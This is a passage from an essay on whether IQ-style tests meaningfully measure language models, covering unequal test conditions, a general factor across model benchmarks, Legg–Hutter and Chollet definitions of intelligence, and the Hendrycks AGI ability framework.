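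Memory is even harder to compare. In the Wechsler digit test, the examiner reads out a string of numbers and the person repeats it from memory. When a language model takes the test, the numbers stay in its prompt while it answers, as if the person had them written on a card. All six models in the Wechsler table got the maximum score on this task. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that putting some tasks into prompts gave the models an advantage.

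Tracking AI may also ask a question up to ten times if a model refuses to answer, and it scores the most recent reply, according to Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026). A person who left the question blank wouldn't get another chance. However, the retries follow refusals, not wrong answers, so a model doesn't get ten chances to get the answer right.

A more serious problem is that models can give different answers to the same easy question. Google DeepMind released a test of this in November 2026. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes it as checking whether models answer simple questions consistently when the tester repeats them or changes them slightly. Psychologists writing an IQ test can usually assume that an adult who knows what seven plus five is will still know it a minute later. On a 35-puzzle test, an average score doesn't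 distinguish a model that always solves the same 30 puzzles from one that solves each puzzle about 86% of the time.

People who want to know what a machine can do may not care that the test conditions were unequal. A client doesn't mind whether an accountant remembers the figures or reads them from a screen, and a model's perfect access to its prompt is an advantage at work. The unequal conditions matter when someone interprets the score as a human rank, because the rank compares the model with people who had 43 seconds and no notes.

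### A general factor among models

Several studies have found that test scores correlate across models as they do across people, which suggests that a model's result on one test is at least a guide to its results on others. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 language models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73.

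*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar pattern with 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and Krakauer found a stronger one with a much smaller sample:

| Group | Number tested | Tests | Share of differences due to the general factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (typical result) | – | – | 40–50% |
| Models in Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
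| Models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Models in Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

A smaller early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found less unity among abilities. It examined 29 models and explained their results with three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

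On these figures, models look more "general" than people. But a general factor describes why some members of a group do better than others, and the reasons can be quite different from one group to another. Among cars, for example, speed, comfort and safety probably go together because expensive cars tend to be better in all three. That doesn't mean a car has a single inner quality that produces them, or that it has anything in common with human g.

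Release date could play the part of price. Suppose a company uses three unrelated methods to improve its models' translation, arithmetic and programming:

| Year | Translation | Arithmetic | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 2024 | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 2025 | 80% | 75% | 85% |

Each pair of skills correlates almost perfectly, although the only connection between them is that the company worked on all three. Krakauer points out that real models have the same problem, since early ones are bad at nearly everything and later ones are good at nearly everything. Their developers also use much of the same internet text and work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks, which makes results rise together.

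Size is another likely cause. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54. They also suggest that test scores correlate more strongly for models than for people partly because many benchmarks have hundreds of questions and models don't get tired. Among tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation between models' scores was lower, at 0.63.

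The choice of tests matters even more. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests required spatial skill, which is partly why they declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence". In the Wechsler results, the models failed at perceptual reasoning. In a study that leaves out the models' weakest area, models that do well on one test will also do well on the others.

Krakauer thinks the factor has weakened as developers have trained models to specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but for only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. He rightly treats this result as provisional, because the two groups contain only eight and four models respectively.

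Even so, the general factor has practical value. A developer who knows a new model's scores on five benchmarks can make a good guess at its score on a sixth of the same kind, whatever makes the scores correlate. In people, the factor also predicts results at school and at work. Predicting scores on other benchmarks doesn't show that a model's general factor can similarly predict results outside benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skills that the models have picked up from their training data.

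### Measures that don't depend on human norms

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without using people as the standard. In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system under test, and the sum covers every environment, μ, that a computer program could describe. V is the system's expected reward in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts for 1/1,024 as much.

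The definition covers people, animals and machines, and practicing one puzzle could not produce a high score. Nobody can calculate the score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can make almost any system look highly intelligent. Universal intelligence is therefore useful mainly for thinking about what "intelligence" could mean.

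In 2019 François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, proposed a more practical definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. If two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, though a test of skill would rate them equal. In Krakauer's summary of Chollet's argument, a system with enough training data can become skilled without any general ability to reason.

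Chollet's definition addresses the problem of practice, but measuring efficiency requires knowing how much practice a system has had. Outsiders can't determine this for a commercial model because companies don't publish their full training data. The ARC tests are meant to avoid this problem by using puzzles that should be new to everyone. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on the latest version are better evidence of learning than a Mensa score, though they cover only one family of tasks.

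The alternative closest to an IQ test still measures machines against people, but with more than one kind of puzzle. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on how test scores correlate. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

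| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These are still the most recent scores, because Hendrycks and colleagues' website listed only the same two models in August 2026. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and its successors would probably do better, at least on vision and reasoning.

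GPT-5's zero for storing memories means it got no credit for learning lasting information from recent experience. People need this ability at work, for example to remember on Friday what a colleague explained on Monday. Matrix puzzles can't detect this weakness, because each puzzle contains everything needed to solve it.

Tests of "working memory" can measure different abilities. GPT-4 Turbo scored 150 for working memory on the Wechsler scale, above 99.9% of people, while GPT-4 got two points out of ten on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The models differ slightly, but the larger reason for the gap is that the second test also covers memory for sounds, pictures, places and long videos. People who are good at remembering digits can usually remember a route at least passably, so psychologists can put the two under one heading without misleading anybody. When they test a model, they need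 to say which kind of memory they tested.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with fixing its ten abilities in advance, which prevents a company from choosing only the ones that suit its model. It also notes that the definition leaves unclear whether a system only has to answer when asked or must also use its abilities without prompting, an ambiguity that affects every IQ test for machines.

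The total has a weakness too, because strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this use of a plain average. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, because neither could store memories. That seems too harsh for GPT-5, which was plainly the more capable of the two. The ten separate scores are more useful than any single number made from them.

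Hendrycks and colleagues describe their score as a measure of human-level thinking, not a direct guide to how much work AI will automate. The co-authors include Gary Marcus and Gabriel Alfour, who are both sceptical of the usual claims about AI intelligence, so people who reject a machine IQ can still accept a broader comparison with human abilities.

### What a puzzle score can show

A study could establish whether an IQ-style score predicts how well a model does real work, though it would be expensive. Researchers would test many models on unfamiliar puzzles, then give them real jobs, such as a month's bookkeeping, and see whether the better puzzle-solvers did better work. The models would need to have been released within the same few months, because newer models are generally better at both and this alone could produce a correlation. Psychologists have decades of data comparing people's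 test scores with their job performance.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 136 on Lott's offline questions, but when Kirgis and colleagues gave it an open research problem, they found nearly all the same failures of judgement as in their other agents. This one case can't settle whether an IQ score means the same for a machine as for a person, because a person with an IQ of 136 and no scientific training would fail too. It does show that a model can have a very able person's puzzle score and a specialist's knowledge and still lack judgement that usually comes with them.

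A machine's IQ is therefore weak evidence that it is generally intelligent, and even weaker evidence that it can do a particular job. It is almost no help in predicting when HLMI or FAOL will arrive, because those dates depend on the last tasks that machines master, which were unlikely to include grid puzzles.

The scores are much better evidence of how well models solve the puzzles themselves. In early 2024 the chatbots Lott tried failed Mensa-style puzzles when he gave them as images, and two years later GPT-5.4 Pro got about 33 of 35 right. Contamination may have helped, but the vision versions of GPT-5.6 also scored 136 on questions that Lott had never published. Anyone who argued in 2024 that language models would never solve visual pattern puzzles was wrong, even if the doubts about norms and invariance are justified.

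Low scores can also be informative. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 130 on questions given in words and 82 on questions given as images, so its developers had a specific weakness to investigate, whatever either number means as an IQ. The number of correct answers is just as useful for finding such weaknesses if the tester keeps the questions, format and model settings the same each time.
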